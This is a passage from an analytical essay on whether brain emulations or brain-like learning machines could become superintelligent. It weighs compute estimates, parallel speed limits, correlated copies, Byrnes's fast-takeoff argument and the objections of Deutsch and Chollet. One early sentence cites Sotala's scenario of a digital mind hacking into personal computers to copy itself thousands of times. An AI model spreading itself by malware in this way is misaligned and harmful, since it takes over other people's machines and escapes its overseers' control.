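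Carlsmith asks how much computing power the tasks require given the right software, which may be very hard to write. But an emulation has to reproduce how the brain does them. Sotala quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that this would most likely take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second.

Suppose that a company has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, or 2 × 10^20 in all. The various estimates don't use quite the same unit, but they lie so far apart that this hardly matters. On paper, the company could run this many copies:

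| Operations a second for one copy at human speed | Where the figure comes from | What 200,000 chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Bostrom's lower estimate | 2,000,000 copies |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 200,000 copies |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper estimate | 2,000 copies |
| 10^18 | Low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range | 200 copies |
| 2 × 10^19 | Blue Brain's level of detail | 10 copies |
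| 10^21 | Carlsmith: unlikely to need more | One copy at a fifth of human speed |
| 10^25 | High end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range | One copy at 1/50,000 of human speed |

Anyone who expects thousands of copies is relying on the upper rows. Sotala, for example, estimates that a digital mind could make 12,000 copies of itself if it hacked into as many personal computers as the most successful malware of the time, and if each computer were a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 model. But he assumes that one mind needs only 10^13 operations a second. If a mind needs 10^18, the bottom of the range he quotes for an upload, all those computers together would run a single mind at about an eighth of human speed.

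The first copies would probably be expensive to run, but later ones could be much cheaper on the same chips. If engineers studied a working emulation and found Bostrom's thousandfold shortcut, the company would gain as much as it would from doubling its hardware ten times.

### Why the same chips would not run one copy 200,000 times faster

Being able to run 200,000 copies on 200,000 chips doesn't mean that the same chips could run one copy 200,000 times faster. The total number of operations is the same, but the parts of one brain have to wait for each other, while separate copies can work independently.

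A program that simulates neurons on many processors moves forward in short steps. At regular intervals, the processors must exchange data on which neurons have fired a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) explains that the shortest delay in passing a signal between neurons sets the length of that interval. A processor that ran further ahead might miss a spike that should have affected its neurons.

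Suppose the shortest delay is one millisecond. At human speed, the processors have a millisecond to do their calculations and exchange the results. At 1,000 times human speed they have a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. At 200,000 times they have five nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 metres, and nobody could fit 200,000 chips and their cooling into a space that small. Engineers could ease the problem by putting closely connected neurons on neighbouring chips, since signals between distant parts of a brain take longer anyway, but a thousandfold speed-up looks far more feasible than a 200,000-fold one.

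Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, is a general form of this limit. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a program's work, the program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster than it would on one. Even if the company's chips could share 99.9% of the work of simulating a brain, 200,000 of them would run the simulation only about 995 times faster than one chip.

Memory, however, favours a few fast copies over many slow ones. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, points out that doubling an emulation's speed takes about twice the computing power but no more memory, while a second copy needs memory of its own. At one byte per synapse, which Bostrom thinks reasonable, a brain with 5 × 10^14 synapses fills 500 terabytes. Bostrom did not expect memory to be the bottleneck, because computers had always had about one byte for each operation per second.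 Chips built for AI have far less. If each of the company's 200,000 chips holds 200 gigabytes, together they have room for 80 copies, each spread over 2,500 chips. The company could then use its spare computing power only by running those copies faster. Copies of the same person might be able to share most of their stored connections until they began to learn different things.

Researchers measure a simulation's speed by its real-time factor, which is the time it takes to run divided by the biological time it covers. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations* credits a simulator called neuroAIx with running a standard model of a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than real time, a factor of 0.05. SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating spiking neurons, took 20 times longer than real time to run the same model at a time resolution of 0.1 milliseconds. It reached real time only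 after its users redistributed the work to suit that particular model.

Much larger simulations exist. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites one of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, a fifth of the number in Bostrom's estimate for a human brain. Constructing a large network is itself a technical problem, which *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) addresses. Researchers can also save computing power by simplifying some of the neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 much simpler ones. The twentyfold speed is for a small circuit, and simulating a larger network requires synchronizing more processors, so that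 speed is poor evidence that anybody could simulate a whole human brain as fast.

Hanson is more optimistic about a single copy. He thinks the cost of running an emulation would rise in proportion to its speed up to at least about a million times human speed. But he expects a typical emulation to run at only about a thousand times human speed, partly because of the distances within a city. Two emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them in less than their reaction time, which at a thousand times human speed requires them to be within 15 kilometres of each other.

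### Work that waits for the outside world

Amdahl's formula also applies to projects with steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a chemist spends 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for reactions to finish. A copy of her that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the project about 9.9 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would raise that only to about 10 times, which is the limit for any thinking speed.

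The fast chemist would gain more by reducing the waiting. She has years of thinking time for each day in the laboratory, so she can choose her experiments carefully, run many of them side by side and replace some with calculations. If she cut the waiting to a tenth, she would finish about 92 times sooner than her original. She could not shorten some delays, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. But even the tenfold gain is large, since most people would call a chemist superhuman if she finished every project ten times sooner than her best rival.

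Any task that involves moving objects would feel tediously slow to her. In the passage that Milan reproduces, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a fall from one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes. Hanson suggests that fast emulations would use tiny bodies that they could control naturally, about a millimetre tall for those running at 1,000 times human speed. He also expects physical travel across a city to seem so slow to them that they would make things very locally.

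Programmers have much less to wait for, and Hanson expects them and managers to be among the faster emulations. One very fast person or a small team might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system. A fast copy would have its clearest advantage in work like this, where it could test ideas as quickly as it thought of them, as long as the computer running its programs ran them fast enough.

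### What the thousandth copy adds

Copies of one expert tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With independent experts, ρ is zero, and averaging a thousand estimates makes the typical error about 32 times smaller. If ρ is 0.8, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies makes the typical error only about 11% smaller, and a million copies do hardly any better.

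An employer could mix copies of different people instead. Hanson expects teams of emulations to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. That would help, but the team's judgement would then depend more on how many different people had agreed to have their brains scanned than on how many copies were made of each. Training one person's copies in different ways should also make their errors somewhat less correlated, though training might not remove a flaw they all inherited from the original. Shared flaws do less harm in work such as programming, where many mistakes appear as soon as somebody runs the program.

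Adding copies may also do little to speed up research, even if the copies are as varied as a human population. Suppose the rate of discovery grows as *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate, and if λ is 0, it has no effect. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter called PhilGoetz argues in effect for an exponent near zero. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total rate of advances hardly changed. He blames the way science is organised, because people in a field have limited attention and most new results go unnoticed.

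Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought it more likely that the easy discoveries had already been made. For the first graphene paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, the researchers put the material on a base, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment in the area required stacking several clean layers in exactly the right positions. If problems get harder in this way, the extra scientists may be contributing a lot even though the rate of discovery stays steady. He doubted that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s, and he is surely right. PhilGoetz also had not put his data online, so his figures are weak evidence that λ is near zero.

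Even a middling value of λ would remove much of the benefit of copying. If 200,000 copies joined a field of 1,000 researchers, the field would be 201 times larger. Discoveries would come 201 times faster if λ were 1, but only 14 times faster if it were 0.5. If the original 1,000 researchers were emulations running 200 times faster, they would also read each other's papers, argue and build on each other's results 200 times faster, so the value of λ would not matter. But they would use up the easy problems sooner, and their samples would take just as long to make as before.

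## The view that reproducing the brain's learning method would lead on to superintelligence

A machine that copied only the brain's way of learning would start out knowing nothing, so engineers could not put it to work immediately, as they could an emulated physicist. But Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a machine would become superintelligent very soon after it became useful at all. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) He uses "superintelligence" roughly as Bostrom did in 1998, to mean an ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

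Chalmers could accept Byrnes's argument and still conclude that copying a brain more and more accurately would not produce AI+. His conclusion was about copying finished brains. He counted machine learning as an extendible method, and a learning algorithm taken from the brain would be a form of machine learning. Its developers would not be trying to match any particular person, so the machine would have no original to equal.

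### One method for every skill

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and is the main source of human intelligence. On this view, one patch of cortex comes to handle vision and another language largely because they receive different signals.

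Bostrom had collected evidence for a similar idea in 1998. Besides the ferret rerouting experiments, he noted that other regions of the cortex can often take over the work of even a large area damaged early in life. The cortex's layers, types of neuron and connections between neurons also look much alike across regions, and even across species.

For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes argues that the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which is 750 megabytes at two bits each. A list of the brain's connections would take 500 terabytes at one byte per synapse, more than 600,000 times as much. The genes therefore can't specify an adult's brain in full, and must contain something more like instructions for building a brain that learns. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees,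 so whatever makes the human brain special probably isn't very complicated.

Byrnes's last piece of evidence is what people have done with the brain's learning method. Without any change to it, they invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the African savannah. A person can also get better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without having been bred for the task. Byrnes expects a machine with the same learning method to learn new jobs by itself, whereas most people assume that humans or other AIs would have to do a lot of development work to prepare an AI for each one.

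The genome's small size shows that a brain learns most of what it knows, but 750 megabytes could still hold many intricate tricks. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* also suspected that parts of the algorithm lie outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell and the womb. Byrnes replied that the genes design that machinery too, and that a builder could ignore much of the brain, such as whatever controls the muscles used in vomiting. The second point is a fair answer because it reduces how much anyone would have to copy.

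Whales and dolphins are a harder case for this view. They have much bigger cortices than ours, apparently built on the same plan, but no abstract language or science. Bostrom raised this objection himself and suggested that the difference might be simple, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, or changes to a few basic parameters. He may be right, but then someone who had worked out the general cortical algorithm could still miss that difference and build a system incapable of abstract language or science.

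It also took a great many people thousands of years to get from farming to rockets, and each of them learned from others. A commenter pointed out that a human brain is nearly useless for reasoning without years of upbringing, and that he knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. Byrnes accepted that the machine would need a suitable environment but didn't think it would be hard to provide. His minimal version is a simulated world where the machine can move around and stack blocks, and free access to the internet, "especially YouTube". He also noted that children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one among themselves, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

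### Bostrom's guess of 2012

In 1998, Bostrom thought that neuroscientists were "not very far" from knowing the brain's learning rules. He made what he called a wild guess that in about fifteen years, by 2012, they would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to use them. He was not predicting a full understanding of the brain or a biologically realistic model of it. He was encouraged by the rapid growth of computational neuroscience, which had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and by new tools such as recording from many electrodes at once.

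It did not happen. In his postscripts of 2005 and 2008, he reported no major breakthrough in general artificial intelligence, and in the second he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Thirteen years after the date he had guessed, Byrnes wrote of the cortex that "nobody knows how it works". There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and some come with toy simulations that have no practical use. Byrnes reasons that if one of the theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

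Bostrom's hardware forecast was much more accurate. In 2005, within the range of dates he had given, a supercomputer passed his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. The delay therefore came from the science, so money and faster chips may not shorten it much.

Byrnes similarly guesses that the missing algorithm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows and that it could take longer. Bostrom's record is a reason to treat this guess with caution. Byrnes defends the lower figure by pointing out that large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of human writing, did not exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. One commenter was unconvinced, arguing that neuroscience is an old field that has never found a core algorithm and might not find one in the next ten years either.

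Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote several of the longest replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, expected faster progress than in the past, partly because many more people will be able to afford to test ideas at the scale of a brain. By a rough estimate, a brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. He put the price of that much computing at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Even so, he gave human-level AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress in language models stalled.

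### Why human level would not be a stopping point

To argue that the machine would go past human level, Byrnes first contrasts it with language models, which he thinks get nearly all their power from imitation. If people tend to write a certain reply in a certain context, a model that has read enough examples will write it too. Imitation gives the model impressive abilities quickly, but he expects those abilities to level off around what people already know.

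A brain doesn't learn this way. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means instead of simply starting to repeat it. A machine that used the brain's method would therefore have to reach human understanding from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned go and chess by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it much better than any human.

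Byrnes infers from this that the hard part comes before superintelligence. To do intellectual work that language models can't do, the machine would already have to use language, notice what it doesn't understand and figure it out. He can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't have stopped the machine earlier. If it can reach human understanding without taking that understanding from people, he expects it to go further with more training and a trivial amount of extra research.

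He then lists what could make it better than a person, under the heading "Plenty of room at the top":

- It could have more neurons.
- It could run faster.
- It could have better motivation, with more curiosity and less interest in status and gossip.
- It could have more of whatever else separates geniuses from ordinary people.
- It could make clones of itself that pool what each has learned and exchange information much faster than people can talk.

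Better motivation may be the easiest of these to underrate. Most people spend little of their lives thinking hard about difficult problems, and a machine that always wanted to would get further with the same ability. "Whatever else separates geniuses" is much less informative, because nobody knows what that is or how to add more of it.

Copying the brain's learning method instead of a finished brain could make it easier for copies to pool what they learn. Hanson doubted that emulations could easily merge what they had learned, but engineers who write a learning algorithm can design it to allow merging. They already train ordinary neural networks by giving different examples to many processors and averaging the corrections that each one computes.

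Byrnes sums up the result as a million extremely fast, telepathic, scaled-up clones of the mathematician John von Neumann. If asked about a subject they had never come across, such as cryptocurrency, they would study it for a day, which for them would be months or years, and would then understand it better than any human expert. Much of their advantage comes from speed and numbers, which an emulation would have too. Chalmers would count the clones as AI+ only because they are "scaled-up". Someone who agrees with Chalmers about speed therefore has to rely on the brain's design being improvable, and Byrnes mostly asserts that it is.

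### What might hold it at human level

Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for arguing that progress will be gradual. The objection is that developers would make their machines bigger, faster and more numerous before they reached human level, to make up for a learning algorithm that was still worse than the brain's. By the time the machines matched people, developers would have used up the advantages that were supposed to carry them further.

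He replies that for progress to be slow, some bottleneck would have to let the machine do impressive work but keep it from becoming superintelligent through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't see what that bottleneck would be, since a missing ingredient that was easy to add wouldn't hold developers up. If they did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much more useful once somebody understood the outline of how it works.

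Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck would be efficiency. The first version to match top experts might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Its owners could afford only a few copies, and he thinks it would take a while to find an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. This is a good answer, because the first program to do a task often needs far more computing than later ones.

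He also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Chess and go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and some of them played quite well with the help of human games and rules of thumb. He estimates from the training curve of a closely related program that going from a skilled go player to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing. He expects real work to be harder. Near the top of the human range, he thinks a tenfold increase in computing would improve an AI by only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times more computing.

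AlphaZero also had the advantage that the rules of go determine exactly who has won, and a program can lose a million games with almost no consequences. Another commenter argued that in most fields, failures have real consequences and data is limited. A machine that learned medicine would have to wait for patients to recover or die. Mathematics and programming are more like go because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A machine might therefore pass human level in those fields long before it did in medicine.

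### A gaming computer and thirty person-years

Byrnes offers several figures and is open about the fact that they are guesses:

| What he is estimating | His guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run one human-level machine at human speed | About one graphics chip (GPU) from a gaming computer |
| Computing needed for training | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Time to train it from "birth" to adult level | A couple of weeks, on about ten data-centre chips |
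| Research needed to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| When the new kind of AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

The figures for training are consistent. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take almost eight months to do that many, and ten chips would take about three weeks.

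But these figures are low by other people's standards. Spread over thirty years of life, 2 × 10^22 operations come to about 2 × 10^13 a second, a fifth of Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain. Memory is a bigger problem. Gaming chips hold a few tens of gigabytes, so 500 terabytes of connections would fill more than ten thousand of them. Byrnes must think that an artificial learner could do without nearly all of that detail. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes and defends it elsewhere. One commenter thought that counting operations ignores the amount of traffic between distant neurons, and doubted that anyone with a GPU or two could build something dangerous.

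Byrnes counts the 0 to 30 person-years from when the new kind of AI first does something impressive that language models can't do, so the figure excludes the search for the algorithm, which he expects to be hard. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as allowing millions of person-years for the same step. His figure doesn't depend on machines improving their own design. He thinks this could happen, but that any AI able to do excellent AI research would already be about as good at everything else.

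His conclusion about superintelligence could hold even if the hardware figure is badly wrong. If his machine reaches the level of a skilled human with 2 × 10^22 operations, and Greenblatt is right about the returns to more computing, getting far beyond the best human would take about 8 × 10^26 operations, roughly forty times as many as training GPT-4 took. A large company could pay for that, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer could not. If the starting figure were a thousand times higher, getting that far would be infeasible until somebody found a better algorithm. The guesses about hardware mostly affect how many people could build a superintelligence, and how suddenly.

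### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Byrnes believes the brain's method has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. A commenter suggested there might instead be about twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover and each making a machine somewhat smarter. Evolution works in small steps and generally keeps a change only if it helps right away, so each innovation should have been useful before the next one appeared. A builder who had found half of them might have a machine with the abilities of an unskilled worker, or one that was very expensive to run, and would need a long time to find the rest.

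Byrnes replied that a machine with important parts missing wouldn't impress anybody, given how much language models can already do. Another commenter compared the builder to someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The engine's cruder ancestors all ran, but the copy may not run until the last piece is added. That is a good point about the order of discovery, but it doesn't show that the brain's parts depend on one another as completely as the engine's do.

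The twenty innovations would affect how gradually a machine reached human level more than whether it could go further. Ordinary people have all twenty, so a builder whose machine matched an ordinary person in everything would have found all or nearly all of them. The builder could then still make the machine faster, larger and more motivated.

Another objection, from Greenblatt, is that a simple idea can take a long time to get working well. He thinks a thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are. Byrnes added a note to the essay in July 2026 in response to the common belief that many small improvements have made language models vastly more efficient. He considers this belief somewhat misleading, and says that where it is true, the reason is the models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, which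 a brain-like machine would not share. His answer depends on his guess that such a machine would need little data or computing.

### Whether anyone would see it coming

A commenter who had worked for years in a laboratory that modelled the cortex hoped that brain-like machines would "learn badly before they learn well", giving people time to notice the danger. Byrnes agreed that they would, but said that the bad stage has already lasted for decades. He said that researchers are improving toy versions that hardly anybody else cares about, and will make them run efficiently while they are still toys. He thinks that once a version can do something important that existing AI can't do better and more cheaply, it will be almost superintelligent.

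This makes Byrnes's view hard to test in advance, because he predicts a lack of impressive brain-like programs. It would count against his view if such a program came into wide use and then stayed at the level of a mediocre employee for several years. Greenblatt expects something closer to that. He thinks somebody with far more hardware will have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also get useful results earlier by combining the new method with imitation of human writing. Byrnes doubts that this would help, since someone who reflexively repeated whatever she heard would probably understand less.

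Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. Byrnes allows up to two years, so we can't infer from this how likely Greenblatt thinks Byrnes's own forecast is.

History also provides an argument against sudden arrival. When a technology could make someone a fortune, many people work on it, and they usually improve it in small steps. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare but names a few, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcase wheels show only that people can overlook something simple when few of them are looking. The chain reaction is a closer parallel, because it had to wait for discoveries in physics, after which progress was fast. He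 also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof might still turn out to be short.

### Whether current models already learn as the cortex does

Several commenters thought that AI developers had largely found what Byrnes was looking for. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". This commenter added that several designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models, but not much better. He concluded that most progress comes from scale and that a cleverer algorithm may not add much. Another commenter replied that the designs may share a limit because they all take the same general approach.

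Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing, since both build a large predictive model of the world. If anything is missing from language models, he would look for it in the older parts of the brain. On his view, human-level AI might be a language model with some additions. Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks AI researchers already know about the useful tricks from the rest of the brain, such as learning from reward, but lack the cortical algorithm.

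One of Bostrom's mistakes partly supports the commenters. In 1998, he wrote that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, worked well for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he expected builders to need learning rules more like the brain's. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections, so a learning method does not have to come from the brain to work at a large scale.

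By early 2026, Byrnes had stopped saying that language models would "plateau", since they might keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do, without ever matching the brain in others. He admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had tried to predict them. But he still doubted that they could build up new knowledge over many years as people do. He did not expect them to invent one field after another if millions of them were sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new human data. He still expected brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years at most.

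If the commenters are right and he is wrong about this, developers can reach superintelligence by improving the learning methods they already have, without discovering the cortical algorithm. His argument that a machine that learns for itself need not stop at human level would apply to those methods too, as long as they can do more than imitate.

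## The view that no brain, copied or improved, could rise far above human level

Byrnes expects that a machine that learns like a person will easily pass human level. The physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher François Chollet give reasons to doubt that any brain could get far above it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything there is to understand, so a machine could think faster and remember more but could not think on a higher level. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in bodies, tools and culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. Both arguments apply equally to a faithful copy, an altered copy and an entirely new design.

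### People as universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the passage at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

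1. If our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper did for centuries.
2. If our brains lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world makes sense only to superhuman beings.
3. To believe in such a realm is to believe in the supernatural, and we have no more reason to do so than to believe in the Greek gods.
4. So people can understand whatever any other mind can.

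The first step relies on the universality of computers. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. A person can do the same by working through the steps by hand. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a 2025 podcast, Deutsch puts the human brain, a chess engine and a large language model on a par in hardware.

But universal hardware does not make something a universal explainer, since a chess engine runs on such hardware and explains nothing. Deutsch agrees, and thinks the difference lies in the program. He also thinks nobody yet understands, even in principle, the program that makes people creative. He guesses that human abilities such as creativity and consciousness arrived together in a single jump, and that a true AI would have to make the same jump. It would then be a person, with the same reach as any other person.

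Deutsch could accept Vinge's claim that a dog's mind would never reach a human insight, however much it was sped up, because a dog is not an explainer at all. But he denies that anything could be above people in the way that people are above dogs.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from a limit on our brains to the supernatural. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but nobody thinks this makes quantum theory supernatural. Human brains might have the same kind of limit, and then part of the world would have an explanation we couldn't grasp. Deutsch's argument is much more convincing as advice to scientists than as evidence about what brains can do. Declaring a problem beyond human understanding is a poor excuse for giving up on it. But as one commenter in the discussion pointed out, if there is something a human can't think of, no human can think of it. We would therefore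 be unable to give an example even if there were many.

### What a universal mind might still fail to do

Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can do in principle, they could still differ greatly in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, although real ones have limited speed and memory.

Universal systems can differ enormously in speed. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. A person working through one second of that computation by hand, at one operation a second, would need about 32 million years. Universality guarantees only that she would get the right answer if she lived long enough.

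Paper also cannot fully replace memory in the head. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 facts in her notebooks, and a discovery depends on noticing how three of them fit together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three facts from 1,000, so checking one combination a second would take her more than five years without a break. A mind that could hold all 1,000 facts at once might see the connection immediately. In practice the scientist would use her judgement to skip most combinations, but the larger mind would do the same.

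Commenters in the online discussion disagreed about whether such limits matter. One argued that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that finite memory limits the concepts a person can entertain. Another replied that people can make more memory as needed. A third agreed but asked where the understanding would be. He could have taught his kindergarten self to carry out Boolean operations, but the child would not have known why he was doing them. Someone who checked a proof with a billion steps would know that each step was correct but might still not know why the theorem was true. Deutsch's argument depends on outside memory helping people understand things, but it may only help them get answers.

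People also differ in what they manage to understand. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch whether the "village idiot" could have created the theory of quantum computing. The host said that 21–24% of Americans are at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence. Deutsch attributes differences between people to the knowledge they have acquired. Literacy does depend on schooling and first language, so the survey doesn't measure a fixed limit. But it is hard to believe that knowledge explains the whole gap between an average student and the best in the same class.

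Deutsch holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them. By his own account, then, minds could differ in how well they guess, as well as in speed and memory. Like the student and the great mathematician searching for the same proof, two minds could both reach every explanation in the end while one made far fewer bad guesses. Universality doesn't rule out a mind that guesses that much better than any person, and such a mind would be superhuman by any practical standard.

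In the 2025 podcast, Deutsch accepted that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will think ten times as much. He said this gives machines no special advantage, because a fast artificial mind is just one "that has a fast computer", and a human can have a fast computer too. But a mind that runs on a faster computer thinks faster, while a human who uses one still thinks at the same speed. If half of a mathematician's work happens in her head, even an infinitely fast laptop can only double her output.

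The mathematician would keep up only if the computer took over part of her thinking, perhaps through a brain implant. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* reports that Deutsch appeals to such augmentation. He may be right that people could upgrade themselves as quickly as they upgrade machines, but that would mean minds can rise above today's human level. Chalmers uses a fixed baseline, so a sufficiently augmented mathematician would herself count as AI+. Deutsch's argument therefore supports the claim that machines need not leave people behind better than the claim that both would stay at today's human level.

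Deutsch has said what would convince him that a machine is a general intelligence. The Decoder article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the answer. He would still not accept that there are levels above the human one, because he would regard the machine as another person. Physicists could presumably follow its solution, even though none of them had found it.

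### Whether people are already at a peak

A more modest claim is that people happen to be near the top of what is possible. Chalmers notes that people might be about as intelligent as any system could be, or they might be at a "local maximum", where no small change to a system like us would make it more intelligent, although very different systems might be more intelligent. The second possibility would make it hard to improve a copied brain step by step.

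Chalmers finds both versions unlikely. He argues that the space of possible computations is vast, and he would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting it. He also cites McDermott's concession that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. This is a good argument, because our species built civilisations soon, in evolutionary terms, after it became able to. We should therefore expect to be near the bottom of the range of minds that can build one.

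The brain's physical limits are also a reason to doubt this view. The brain had to evolve to run on about 20 watts. Even if evolution had produced the best possible design for that amount of power, we could infer very little about what a brain supplied by a power station could do.

Chalmers argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be a local maximum, because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways and at least one of them probably leads upwards. If there were 100 independent ways to change a brain slightly, each with an even chance of helping, the chance that none would help would be one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. The chances are not really even, though, because natural selection tends to keep changes that help, so most of the easy improvements may already be in place.

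Chalmers's conclusion still holds because evolution selects for leaving descendants. A change that made people better at physics and also hungrier or less interested in having children would have died out, but an engineer could still make it. Engineers can also do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". They can build a promising design directly even if it is very different from the current one, whereas evolution has to get there through a series of working animals. Neither point proves that a copied brain has easy improvements left, but they do show that even if evolution has stopped here, we can't infer that intelligence has peaked.

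### The brain as one part of a larger system

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary of the 2017 essay, which describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet adds that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". On this view, someone given a much better brain, with everything else unchanged, would soon run into limits that the brain could not remove, so Chollet doesn't need to claim that brains are near any limit.

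The body is part of that system. Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018) quotes Chollet's argument that the human brain has built-in assumptions about the body it will control. He imagines putting a new human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and asks whether it would survive more than a few days.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked two of the essay's other arguments. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats blind search when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says it has no useful implications for the limits of AI. He is right, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. The theorem is compatible with people being much better than chimpanzees at a huge range of real problems.

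Chollet had also argued that people with extraordinarily high intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Chollet could reply that many equally gifted people achieved nothing remarkable because they were poor, unlucky or born too early. That would show that a good brain is not enough on its own, but a better one could still add a lot. Von Neumann's colleagues worked at the same time and had the same libraries, yet most of them achieved less than he did.

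One can test whether the brain or the environment is the bottleneck by varying each while holding the other fixed. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, with human company and tools, never learn to hold a conversation, because their brains differ from ours. People who lived 20,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but none of them could have built a radio, because they lacked our culture. Chollet is right that culture accounts for most of what people have gained since then, but this does not show that a change in the brain would now have no effect.

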